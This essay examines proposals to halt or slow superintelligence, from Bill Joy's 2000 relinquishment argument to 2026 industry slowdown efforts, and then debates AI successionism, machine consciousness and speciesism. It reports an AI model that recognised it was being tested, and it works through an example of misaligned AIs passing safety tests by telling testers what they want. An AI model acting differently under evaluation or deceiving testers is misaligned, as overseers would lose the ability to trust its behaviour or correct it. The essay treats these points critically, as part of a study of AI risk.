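The best-known call to stop came from Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In the autumn of 1998, he met Ray Kurzweil after a conference and heard him say that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of this as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil and believed that computers would be powerful enough by 2030 to make it possible.

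In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described being most troubled by a passage in Kurzweil's next book about people becoming so dependent on machines that switching them off would be suicide. He then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss the reasoning.

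Joy then found similar material in *Robot*, where Moravec wrote that when North and South America joined, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, by bidding up the price of land and energy until humans could not afford to live. He thought taxes could prevent this for a while. Joy took the passage as a warning and did not accept Moravec's consolation, writing that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

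Joy was most afraid of self-replication. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. An engineered virus, a microscopic machine or an intelligent robot could make copies of itself, so a single accident might spread everywhere. He also thought small groups could build such things, because he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, while a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities. Private companies were developing the new technologies for profit, which made them harder to control than weapons from government laboratories.

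His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He thought inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks, so people would lose some privacy and companies some secrecy. Scientists would need to take an oath like the one doctors take, and have the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

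### The replies

On 1 April 2000, Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec met at Stanford for a symposium on whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised it and admitted choosing speakers sympathetic to the idea of machine minds. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an audience member's account in The Integrity Papers, estimated the crowd at 700 to 800 and described Joy as cast as the naysayer. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up developing software because it might harm the world. Everyone laughed, but half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that some caution was probably wise.

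Joy had pointed out that the new technologies needed no special materials and that people could develop them on a small scale. Moravec replied that, for this reason, the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero". In the transcript, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he also argued that societies could adapt to the danger, much as animals evolved immune systems. Dynamite is widely available and sometimes kills people, but societies have learned to cope with it. If someone engineered a disease, he expected a thousand times as many people to work on the cure as had worked on the disease. His argument is encouraging about threats that leave most people alive, but it doesn't cover a threat that kills too many people for a society to learn from it.

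Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, doubted that replacement was likely. In his talk, published on The Technium as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that new species usually find new ways of living instead of displacing old ones, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as comets or changes in climate. But humans have caused many extinctions because they wanted the land, even though they had no interest in taking over the victims' way of life.

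Max More replied to Joy five weeks later in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would never agree to give up such useful technologies, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would be disarming themselves. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, along with defences against them. He also thought relinquishment was wrong because it would leave billions of people to die of diseases that might become curable. He found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and might reject relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because it would end the free search for knowledge.

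Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took a position between the two. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and that people should give up some kinds of technology, but he wanted the bans to be "fine grained". For example, nanotechnologists might agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, or design machines that had to get their copying instructions from a central computer that could withhold them. He expected broader bans to drive research underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

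He also thought nobody could stop the general trend, because it consisted of millions of small improvements, each of which paid for itself. His own company sold speech recognition software. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and the company couldn't even give away the version before that. To stop this progression, he wrote, people would have to "repeal capitalism".

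The story is good evidence that no single company can safely stop improving its product, but the old version was worthless because customers could buy a better one. If a law had stopped every company from selling the newer version, people would have kept paying for the old one. Kurzweil's narrow bans are also easier to define for nanotechnology than for AI, because few people would buy a machine that copies itself in the wild, while an AI that can improve itself is what many developers most want to build.

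### Is it really inevitable?

Unlike an asteroid on course for Earth, a superintelligence would arrive only if particular people paid for it, built it and ran it. The inevitability argument starts from a reasonable claim about what each of them will do if the others carry on, but that claim does not show that all of them together could not stop. Similarly, a quota that binds all the boats can sometimes save a fishery that no single boat could save by staying in port.

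The chance that someone will succeed also depends on how many groups can try. Suppose that twenty groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of building a superintelligence in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. If only three groups have the means, it falls to about 14 per cent. Even with three groups, success is nearly certain over a thousand years, which is the timescale Yudkowsky used in his argument. But a delay of fifty years can still be worthwhile if people use the time to make superintelligence safer.

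The history of other technologies gives some support to both sides.

| Technology | What happened | What a cheat would gain | Can others detect cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | An arms race, but only nine countries have them | Great military power | Often, from large plants and radioactive traces |
| Biological weapons | Most countries gave them up, but the Soviet Union cheated | Little on the battlefield | Rarely, since the work resembles vaccine research |
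| Human cloning | Many countries banned it, and nobody has confirmed a birth | Little | Rarely, unless someone announces it |
| Advanced AI | Developers are racing, with short pauses | Money and military power | Partly, since large data centres are visible but research is not |

Joy's favourite example was biological weapons. The United States gave them up without waiting for anyone else, because it realised that others could easily copy whatever it invented. Most countries then signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Joy called this "a shining example of relinquishment", but the treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret programme. Vinge would have predicted that someone would continue after others stopped, but the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage, because the United States could deter an attack by other means.

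Joy feared that people would repeat their failure with nuclear weapons. American scientists began work on the bomb because they thought Hitler might get one, but they continued after Germany surrendered. A plan for international control reached the United Nations in 1946 and failed, and three years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. But treaties and pressure have since kept the number of nuclear states far below what many people expected in the 1960s, even though a bomb would make any country safer from invasion.

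People seem to hold back from a technology most reliably when it brings little advantage, or when they would notice if someone cheated. AI brings a large advantage, which makes restraint less likely. Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute where Moravec worked, predicted that none of the forecasts by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he doubted that society would spend billions of dollars on robots that exceeded human abilities. But in November 2026, the AI company Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering.

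A ban on advanced AI would be easier to enforce, at least for now, than Joy or Moravec expected. They both assumed that people could build the dangerous machines on a small scale without special materials. But the most capable AI systems of the 2020s need huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few factories can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. As programmers learn to do more with less computing power, smaller and less visible groups may be able to catch up.

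### Gambling with other people's lives

Even if nobody could stop superintelligence, its builders would need to justify building it. Joy reports that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that risk equaled roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The atmosphere did not burn, but the scientists had accepted the risk for all of those people without asking them.

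The optimists of 2000 had much worse odds in mind. Joy quotes Kurzweil as saying that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". The consent objection is that a few people have no right to take such a gamble with everyone's survival, however good the prize. Max More could reasonably risk his own life because he found mere survival inadequate, but many of the people whose lives he would also be risking are content to survive.

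The objection can't require everyone's agreement, because then nobody could drive a car or open a chemical plant. People accept such risks when they are small, when most people share the benefits, and when those affected can vote out whoever sets the rules. A project that might end human history is not a small risk, and those affected can't vote out the heads of a private laboratory that answers only to its investors.

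Yudkowsky wrote in the *Principles* that "the Singularity belongs to humanity", but he meant that anyone was entitled to help with it, not that anyone could refuse it. His requirement that Singularitarians share humanity's fate did not give anyone else a say either.

Another possible answer appeals to what people would want if they understood more. Yudkowsky considered whether superintelligences might be right to break humanity up for its atoms. If they were, he wrote, people made wise enough to see why "would agree and commit suicide". His later plan for an AI that carries out what people would want if they knew more is a far kinder use of the same idea. Doctors also rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who would probably agree. But they may not overrule a conscious patient's refusal on the grounds that a wiser version of her would consent.

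More answered that doing nothing is also a gamble, and that nobody agreed to grow old and die either. He called ageing the "serial extinction" of humanity. This is a fair point against people who treat delay as harmless. A ban also imposes a choice, because a dying woman who would gladly take the risk loses her chance of a cure. But a surgeon still needs permission to perform risky surgery, even when a dangerous illness gives the patient a reason to consider it.

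The most plausible defence again relies on inevitability. If a reckless group is certain to build a superintelligence with a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and a careful group could get there first with a 10 per cent risk, almost anyone would want the careful group to go ahead. However, this argument holds only if the reckless group is certain to succeed and the careful group doesn't make it hurry. Several competitors could also each believe that they are the careful one and start building for that reason, which would create the race they use to justify building.

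### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement that made public consent an explicit condition for developing superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on development until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

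There is not much buy-in yet, at least in the United States. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or should never be developed, while 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. Rodriguez (2026) said in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

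These answers are hard to interpret. The 64 per cent combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would welcome it once it was safe, and many transhumanists belong to the second group. People who answered "too fast" might fear extinction or losing their jobs. Other surveys use more neutral wording but are less directly about the subject. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, and a tenth said they were more excited than concerned. None of these surveys measured how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for a cure for ageing, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people who would bear that risk. The results are still good evidence that the public has not agreed to the gamble.

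### Slowing down in practice

By 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for a way to slow it down. On 28 July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They also agreed with Vinge about incentives, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they did not conclude that slowing down was impossible. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it, though this was not yet a decision to use them.

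OpenAI's conduct that summer fits Vinge's account only in part. Rodriguez writes that the company paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. A company that could think only about competition would not have taken such an expensive step. But the testers found that about half the time Astra could tell they were testing it, so its good behaviour proved little. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI's rules since 2025 have also allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without them. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that competition would weaken safety rules in this way.

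On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories, which rarely agree, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. An agreement between them might create legal problems, though, because competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advised the laboratories on how to reduce that risk.

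Anthropic then delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He said that no accident had prompted it and that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to making them safer. Smaller research projects continued, so the real delay will be shorter. Amodei also argued that only a law could make every company comply, and wanted regulators to be able to block the release of dangerous models.

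In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that AI companies disclose how they use their computers, that independent auditors check the figures, and that the companies then move most of their computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 64 to 19 per cent. They estimated that a stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They thought even that would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and wanted governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

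ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the claim that someone else will get there first, and argues that an American slowdown would not simply hand the lead to China. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of that help. Computing power also brings diminishing returns. If each step forward takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its supply falls back by only about a third of a step.

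This weakens Vinge's argument as it applies to a slowdown of some months, and it suggests that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement. It does much less to support the kind of halt that Yudkowsky wants. A country that has been following the leader will still overtake it if the leader stops, so a ban lasting years would need China to stop as well.

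## Would a world of machines without people be worth having?

People who want to halt superintelligence assume that losing humanity would be a catastrophe. Moravec disagreed in 1988, and some people who build AI disagree now. Their view, recently named successionism, is that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity. Whether this view is right depends on whether the machines would feel anything, what they would value, and whether people are entitled to prefer their own kind.

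### Who believes it now?

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel described an invitation-only symposium of successionists at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organiser was Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor". Afterwards, a researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. His reasoning applies Moravec's argument from cultural inheritance to machines that now exist.

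Samuel calls the view highly influential, but an event for believers can't show how many of them there are. An earlier event in San Francisco drew about 100 people, according to a June 2025 *Wired* report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who writes about the people building AI, found that their motives vary. According to Qureshi's summary of a June 2026 podcast interview with her, these include belief in a worthy successor, optimism for humanity and fear of a "permanent underclass".

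Some people expect AI to take over but don't welcome it. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recalls a man at a large AI laboratory telling her that permanent rule by a benevolent machine was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other. The author David Price calls those who do welcome it "cheerful apocalyptics", a term Landymore repeats in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The term doesn't fit the man Teslo met, who accepts that human-led history will end but doesn't accept that this is good.

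In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres argues that the word "successionism" obscures how many people want posthumans to take over from our species. Torres says most transhumanists in Silicon Valley want this too, but hope to become those posthumans themselves. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote in 2017 that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one.

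Altman preferred the merger. Elon Musk used the same image in October 2026, when he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took this as approval of replacing humanity. Musk did not say what would happen to humanity afterwards.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tried to explain why the idea appeals to people close to the technology. Kulveit argued that working on something so dangerous creates a painful tension, and that ideas spread when they relieve it. Successionism does this well by making the AI developer a hero on the right side of history and promising that the future will be good. This may explain why someone finds the view comforting, but it doesn't show that the view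 is false. The explanation only partly fits Yudkowsky in 1998, who cast himself as a hero but expected that his reward might be a painful death.

### Would anybody be there?

If machines feel nothing, replacing people with them benefits nobody. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pictured a society of technological marvels with no conscious beings, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a world without anyone choosing it. Suppose accountants whose minds have been uploaded to computers are competing for work. One of them replaces her mental arithmetic with a standard module that is faster and feels nothing. Later she does the same with her planning, and then with her judgement of clients. Each change wins her more business, while accountants who keep their whole minds lose clients. Eventually, software that feels nothing does all the accounting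 perfectly.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known reason to think that any computer might be this empty. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside post questions in Chinese through a slot. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes, and posts them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer also only matches shapes to rules, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding. He thought the same about consciousness, which he believed brains produce through their biology, much as stomachs digest food.

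Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature wince and pull away, and it could occur in any material. Functionalists usually reply to Searle that the man is only one part of a system, and nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work in an open field. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A functionalist can say that the field now contains two minds, and that one speaks Chinese but has no contact with the other. That sounds strange, but the scenario is already strange because it requires a man to memorise a rulebook that can answer any question.

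Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator does add. Much of the dispute is about whether simulating feeling would produce real feeling, as simulating a calculator produces real addition, and neither side has found a way to test this.

The functionalists' best argument comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 1995 considered an operation much like Moravec's surgery. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that pass on the same signals, so her behaviour never changes. If chips can't support consciousness, then either her experience disappears all at once when the surgeons replace one particular neuron, or it slowly fades while she goes on sincerely saying that an apple looks bright red. Chalmers thought both very unlikely, and concluded that a machine organised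 like a brain would be conscious too.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only machines that copy the organisation of a brain. It gives much more support to people who hope to upload themselves than to people who would hand the world to an AI with a completely different design.

Moravec and Kurzweil relied on a looser test. As Charles Rubin explained in The New Atlantis, they thought we know other people are conscious only from outward signs, so a machine that gave the same signs would have an equal claim to being conscious. That argument was reasonable in the 1990s, but it has become weaker because engineers now train AI systems on an enormous amount of writing by conscious people. These systems can therefore describe feelings such as heartbreak whether or not they feel anything.

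The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a modern view related to Searle's. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. He warns that people who sell their minds "too cheaply" to machines overestimate the machines and underestimate themselves.

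Unlike ordinary computers, living things continually build and maintain themselves, as when a cut heals. This property is called autopoiesis. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubted that consciousness requires it. He also argued that engineers could design standard AI systems to maintain and construct themselves, so a requirement for autopoiesis might not exclude AI for long. His point weakens the claim that no machine could ever be conscious, but it gives no reason to think that any existing machine is.

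Faggella needs an answer to this question more than most people do. He told his New York audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further. But if the AI feels nothing, replacing humanity with it would end the consciousness he wants to preserve.

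Uncertainty about whether machines can feel is a reason to delay a handover, even if the expected number of conscious successors is large. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI successors would be conscious, and that there would be a hundred of them for every person now alive. A successionist might argue that the risk is justified because the expected number of conscious successors is ten for each person lost. But Bostrom's point that delay matters very little when the future is so long applies here too. People could spend a century finding out whether machines can feel, and go ahead only if the answer was yes. A century might not be long enough, but nobody could discover the mistake after a handover to machines that feel nothing. The calculation also counts every conscious machine as a gain, although some of them might be miserable.

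### What would a successor have to carry on?

A conscious machine could still be cruel or dull, so successionists have to say what else they want from it. *Wired* reports that Faggella defines a worthy successor as one so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it, rather than people, decide how life develops from then on.

Faggella thinks a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep developing, so that it discovers kinds of experience and value that people could never reach. He borrows the word "autopoiesis" for the second trait, and calls the power of life to expand in this way "potentia". Moravec had predicted that competition would shape his robots into whatever survived best, and he hardly asked whether the result would deserve to inherit anything. Faggella's conditions are therefore an advance on the 1990s. They also give him a reason to object to a careless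 race, since most of the machines that companies might build would not meet them.

The conditions are hard to apply, though. The writer David Shapiro used to believe in replacement and still finds the arguments for it compelling. But in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), the clearest meaning he can find for potentia is "the spark of life".

More precise goals have their own problems. Suppose the successor should carry on complexity, since brains, forests and cities are all complex. One standard mathematical definition measures the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. *Hamlet* scores fairly high, but a random string of letters of the same length scores higher, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. A machine that maximised this kind of complexity would fill the universe with noise. The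 example is a variation on Yudkowsky's argument that losing one human value can ruin the rest.

Even people who take the idea of a successor seriously disagree about what it should preserve. Faggella puts the question to researchers on his podcast. In The Trajectory's *Anders Sandberg*, the old Extropian talks about "blooming the space of intelligence and value". Podm8 lists other episodes whose titles mention a "knowledge-preserving" AI (with the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins), one that "evolves our values without replacing them" (with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson), and one that "saves room for us" (with Bostrom). Titles are only a rough guide to the guests' views, but a machine could easily fit one of these descriptions and not another. For example, it could preserve everything humans ever discovered without caring about anything they loved.

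Faggella describes what would be gained in surprisingly human terms. In the interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he imagined simulating "a trillion years of vastly expansive post-human bliss", and his examples included Shakespeare writing his best sonnet, falling in love and eating ice cream.

Rubin had noticed the same habit in Moravec and Kurzweil. To make their future attractive, they had to describe it in terms that appeal to human readers, although by their own account it would not be a human world. He doubted that the lemur among our distant ancestors could have imagined a good human life. It would react to our world with fear and confusion, and Rubin expected that we would react the same way to the future Moravec and Kurzweil described. He concluded that "any sufficiently advanced benevolence may be indistinguishable from malevolence."

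This is a problem for Faggella's definition, which relies on people gladly preferring the successor. If they can understand why its plans are good, the successor is pursuing something humans already value, and they might be able to pursue it themselves with the machine's help. If they can't understand, they have no good reason to prefer the successor.

The best reply is that people often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still choose her surgeon sensibly, but she does so by looking at what happened to earlier patients, and she can go to someone else next time. A handover to machines would have no earlier cases to inspect and couldn't be reversed.

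Testing the machine beforehand would help less than it seems. Suppose that ten out of a hundred AIs would be worthy successors, and that a test passes nine of those ten. The other ninety have an incentive to give the answers people want to hear, and 30 per cent of them, or 27, also pass. Only nine of the 36 that pass are worthy, so trusting the test would be a mistake three times out of four. Repeating it would remove the AIs that passed by chance, but not those that can work out which answers the testers want. A gradual handover has a similar weakness, because a machine may behave well only while people can take its power back.

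None of this rules out a successor in an emergency. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argued that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should protect humanity from extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction anyway, they thought it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve that value and hand it down. Preparing for that case is different from ending humanity early so that a successor can take over, because people who could otherwise survive have far more to lose by leaving the world to a machine they can't fully verify than people who are certain to die.

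### Are human limits only defects?

Successionists often begin from dissatisfaction with being human, and if people are machines with faults, it seems natural to build better ones. Rubin quoted Moravec's complaint about his "very insistent drives", which take enormous effort to satisfy and are never completely appeased. The body also seems badly designed. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, a flaw that an engineer would avoid in a camera.

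Rubin thought this misunderstood the purpose of human limits. Many of the qualities people most admire, such as courage and charity, make sense only among beings who can suffer and die. A woman who runs into a burning house to save a neighbour is brave because the fire could kill her. If she had a backup copy of herself at home, the rescue would still be useful, but she would be risking much less.

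The example also shows where the argument is weak. People don't let houses burn to create opportunities for courage. Vaccination removed many occasions for heroic nursing, and the world is better for it. Rubin accepted that people should relieve real hardship, so he needed a way to distinguish the limits that give life its value from those that merely hurt, but he didn't supply one.

He had a better argument about desire. People want immortality because they are going to die, and endless satisfaction because they are so often unsatisfied. A machine without these limits would have no reason to share the wishes that made its existence seem attractive. The successionist therefore promises to fulfil people's dreams, but gives that fulfilment to beings who never had those dreams. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* finds the same problem with the word "us" in hopes that "trillions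 of years lie ahead of us", since human minds and bodies can feel, think and travel only so much.

Rubin also told a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies and wants only to go on being a carter in the World to Come. God grants the wish. The carter knows what he loves, and more intelligence would not necessarily bring him more of it, though a roboticist might think he lacks imagination. Rubin asked whether a Chinese peasant had any place in the future that Moravec and Kurzweil planned for "us", and he suspected that they had described a world for people like themselves. Most people, unlike Moravec, are not bored with human life.

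### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Samuel recounts that in 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, gave a fuller account in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. As Tegmark understood him, Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Most of what the public knows about the exchange comes from Musk and Tegmark, so it may not represent Page's reasons fairly.

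The accusation predates the party, since Rubin observed in 2003 that, on Moravec's view of evolution, it becomes "speciesism" to think that humans deserve better than other extinct species. The word comes from the animal rights movement. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that a pig's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human. Ryder and Singer wanted the stronger species to stop hurting weaker ones, whereas Page applied the word to people who did not want to make way for a stronger species that did not exist yet.

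Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has made the most developed case that people should welcome AI succession. In a 2023 talk he asked why anyone would want greater beings to stay subservient, and quoted Moravec in support. He set out the reasoning in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could control what happens.
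2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that either AIs or enhanced humans will inevitably take over, and he argued that people should be proud of it. In his account, the universe began with dust, which formed stars, and their planets gave rise to living things that copy themselves. People have children without understanding how a mind works, but they will understand the minds they design. Sutton considers this one of the great transitions in the history of the universe.

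His four steps may be right as a forecast, but they don't show whether the result is good. Being a new stage in the history of the universe doesn't make it good either, since the stars burning out will also be a new stage. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the pro-AI movement called effective accelerationism, writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but that is a preference, and physics doesn't require anyone else to share it.

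Sutton's most persuasive point is that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring or as strangers, just as societies have often learned to accept people they once excluded. But accepting those people did not require a society's existing members to die out.

Hanson, who doubted the Singularity in 1998, argued in 2023 that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Even without AI, our distant descendants would probably hold all the power and have values we would find strange or offensive. A devout Victorian might have been horrified by how her great-grandchildren live, but few people think she had a right to prevent it. Hanson asked why, if we accept this from biological descendants, we should not accept it from artificial ones.

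This is a strong reply to anyone who wants human values to stay the same forever. It is also the best part of the old comparison with children, because it doesn't require robots to be like babies. However, the Victorian's great-grandchildren took nothing from her that she needed to live. If AI develops as quickly as its enthusiasts hope, the people who object to the new values will still be alive, and may need the land and energy that the machines would use. Hanson's comparison works for a replacement that takes many generations and kills nobody, but much less well for one that happens within a lifetime.

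The philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge of speciesism more directly in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. In his view, people who think humans have no special importance because the universe is so vast and indifferent make the same mistake as those who believed humans were the centre of creation, since both assume a cosmic scale of importance. Humans are important to themselves, and Williams thought that was a perfectly good basis for ethics. Samuel makes a similar reply to the successionists when she writes that value is always value *to* someone.

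Williams then imagined wise, fair and well-meaning aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without humans. Some people might be convinced and decide to help the aliens. Williams thought the appropriate question for them was "Which side are you on?" The example resembles the 1998 debate on the Extropians list, where Yudkowsky said he would accept a superintelligence's judgement that humanity should die.

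One worry is that racists also ask people which side they are on. Williams answered that racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "she's a human being" can be a reason to help someone without any theory behind it. This answer is not quite enough, because a racist could drop the theory and say that he just prefers his own race. It is more useful to ask what a preference permits, since a father may pull his own daughter out of a river before helping a stranger's child, but may not push the stranger's child in.

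By that standard, people may refuse to build a successor and defend themselves against one. Some recent critics of successionism compare this to defending one's territory, which people may do without proving that they deserve it from some universal standpoint. But the idea needs limits, because the head of an AI company could use the same argument to defend a dangerous project, and an AI could use it to justify taking the Earth.

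Page's accusation has force against people who would mistreat conscious machines. If AIs came to feel pain, ignoring their pain because they were made of silicon would be prejudice, and Moravec's plan to keep superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage" would be hard to defend. A world where humans kept control by making billions of machines suffer could be worse than one without humans. People can avoid that without dying out, by treating such machines decently or by not creating them.

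### What do possible beings deserve?

The people alive today also have a claim against being harmed, which a future successor lacks. A couple who decide not to have a third child wrong no one, because that child never exists. But if they killed their second child to make room for a happier one, they would do something terrible. Similarly, deciding not to build a trillion blissful machines wrongs no one, but killing eight billion people to make room for them would wrong every person killed.

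Utilitarians who care about the total amount of happiness reject this difference. They think a happy life that never happens is a loss even if nobody is there to feel it. Common sense gives them some support. If everyone alive agreed to have no more children and lived out their lives in comfort, most people would still think something valuable had ended, although no possible child could complain. So claims can't be the whole of ethics. But if only the total counts, it would be right to kill the second child whenever two happier ones could take her place, which most people find harder to believe than the idea that existing people come first.

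The argument from claims gives people a strong reason not to create successors who would need to take their place. But once conscious machines exist, they have claims too, and killing them to make room for humans would be wrong for the same reason.

Total utilitarians don't need to choose between humans and machines. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered machines that could turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than people can. They compared giving these machines everything with giving them 99.99 per cent and leaving humans the rest. If only total happiness counts, the second option is almost exactly as good. For humans, it could be nearly as good as having everything, because the machines would make the world so rich.

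A civilisation of machines could leave the Earth to its present inhabitants and still capture almost all of the Sun's light, since the planet receives only about one part in two billion of it. Moravec's machines came back for the Earth because they were competing for every scrap of matter, but the moral case for machine happiness does not require them to take it.

Torres thinks coexistence of this kind is "totally implausible". Humans would be useless to posthumans and would go on using up resources, so Torres sees no reason why posthumans would keep them for long. This prediction may well be right about successors who resemble Moravec's. A machine that killed eight billion people for the last two-billionth of the Sun's light would hardly be a worthy successor, but people could not be sure before the handover that they weren't building one.

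## Was the Singularity a religion in technical form?

Faggella's flame and his trillion years of bliss sound like a sermon. Critics had noticed the same tone in Moravec and Kurzweil years earlier, and some concluded that the Singularity was an old religious story retold with computers.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the most detailed case for seeing the Singularity as religious. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he argued that popular books on robotics give scientific authority to three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from this world, longing for a heavenly one, and new bodies to live in there. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds a fourth element, a world split in two, and lists it before the others.

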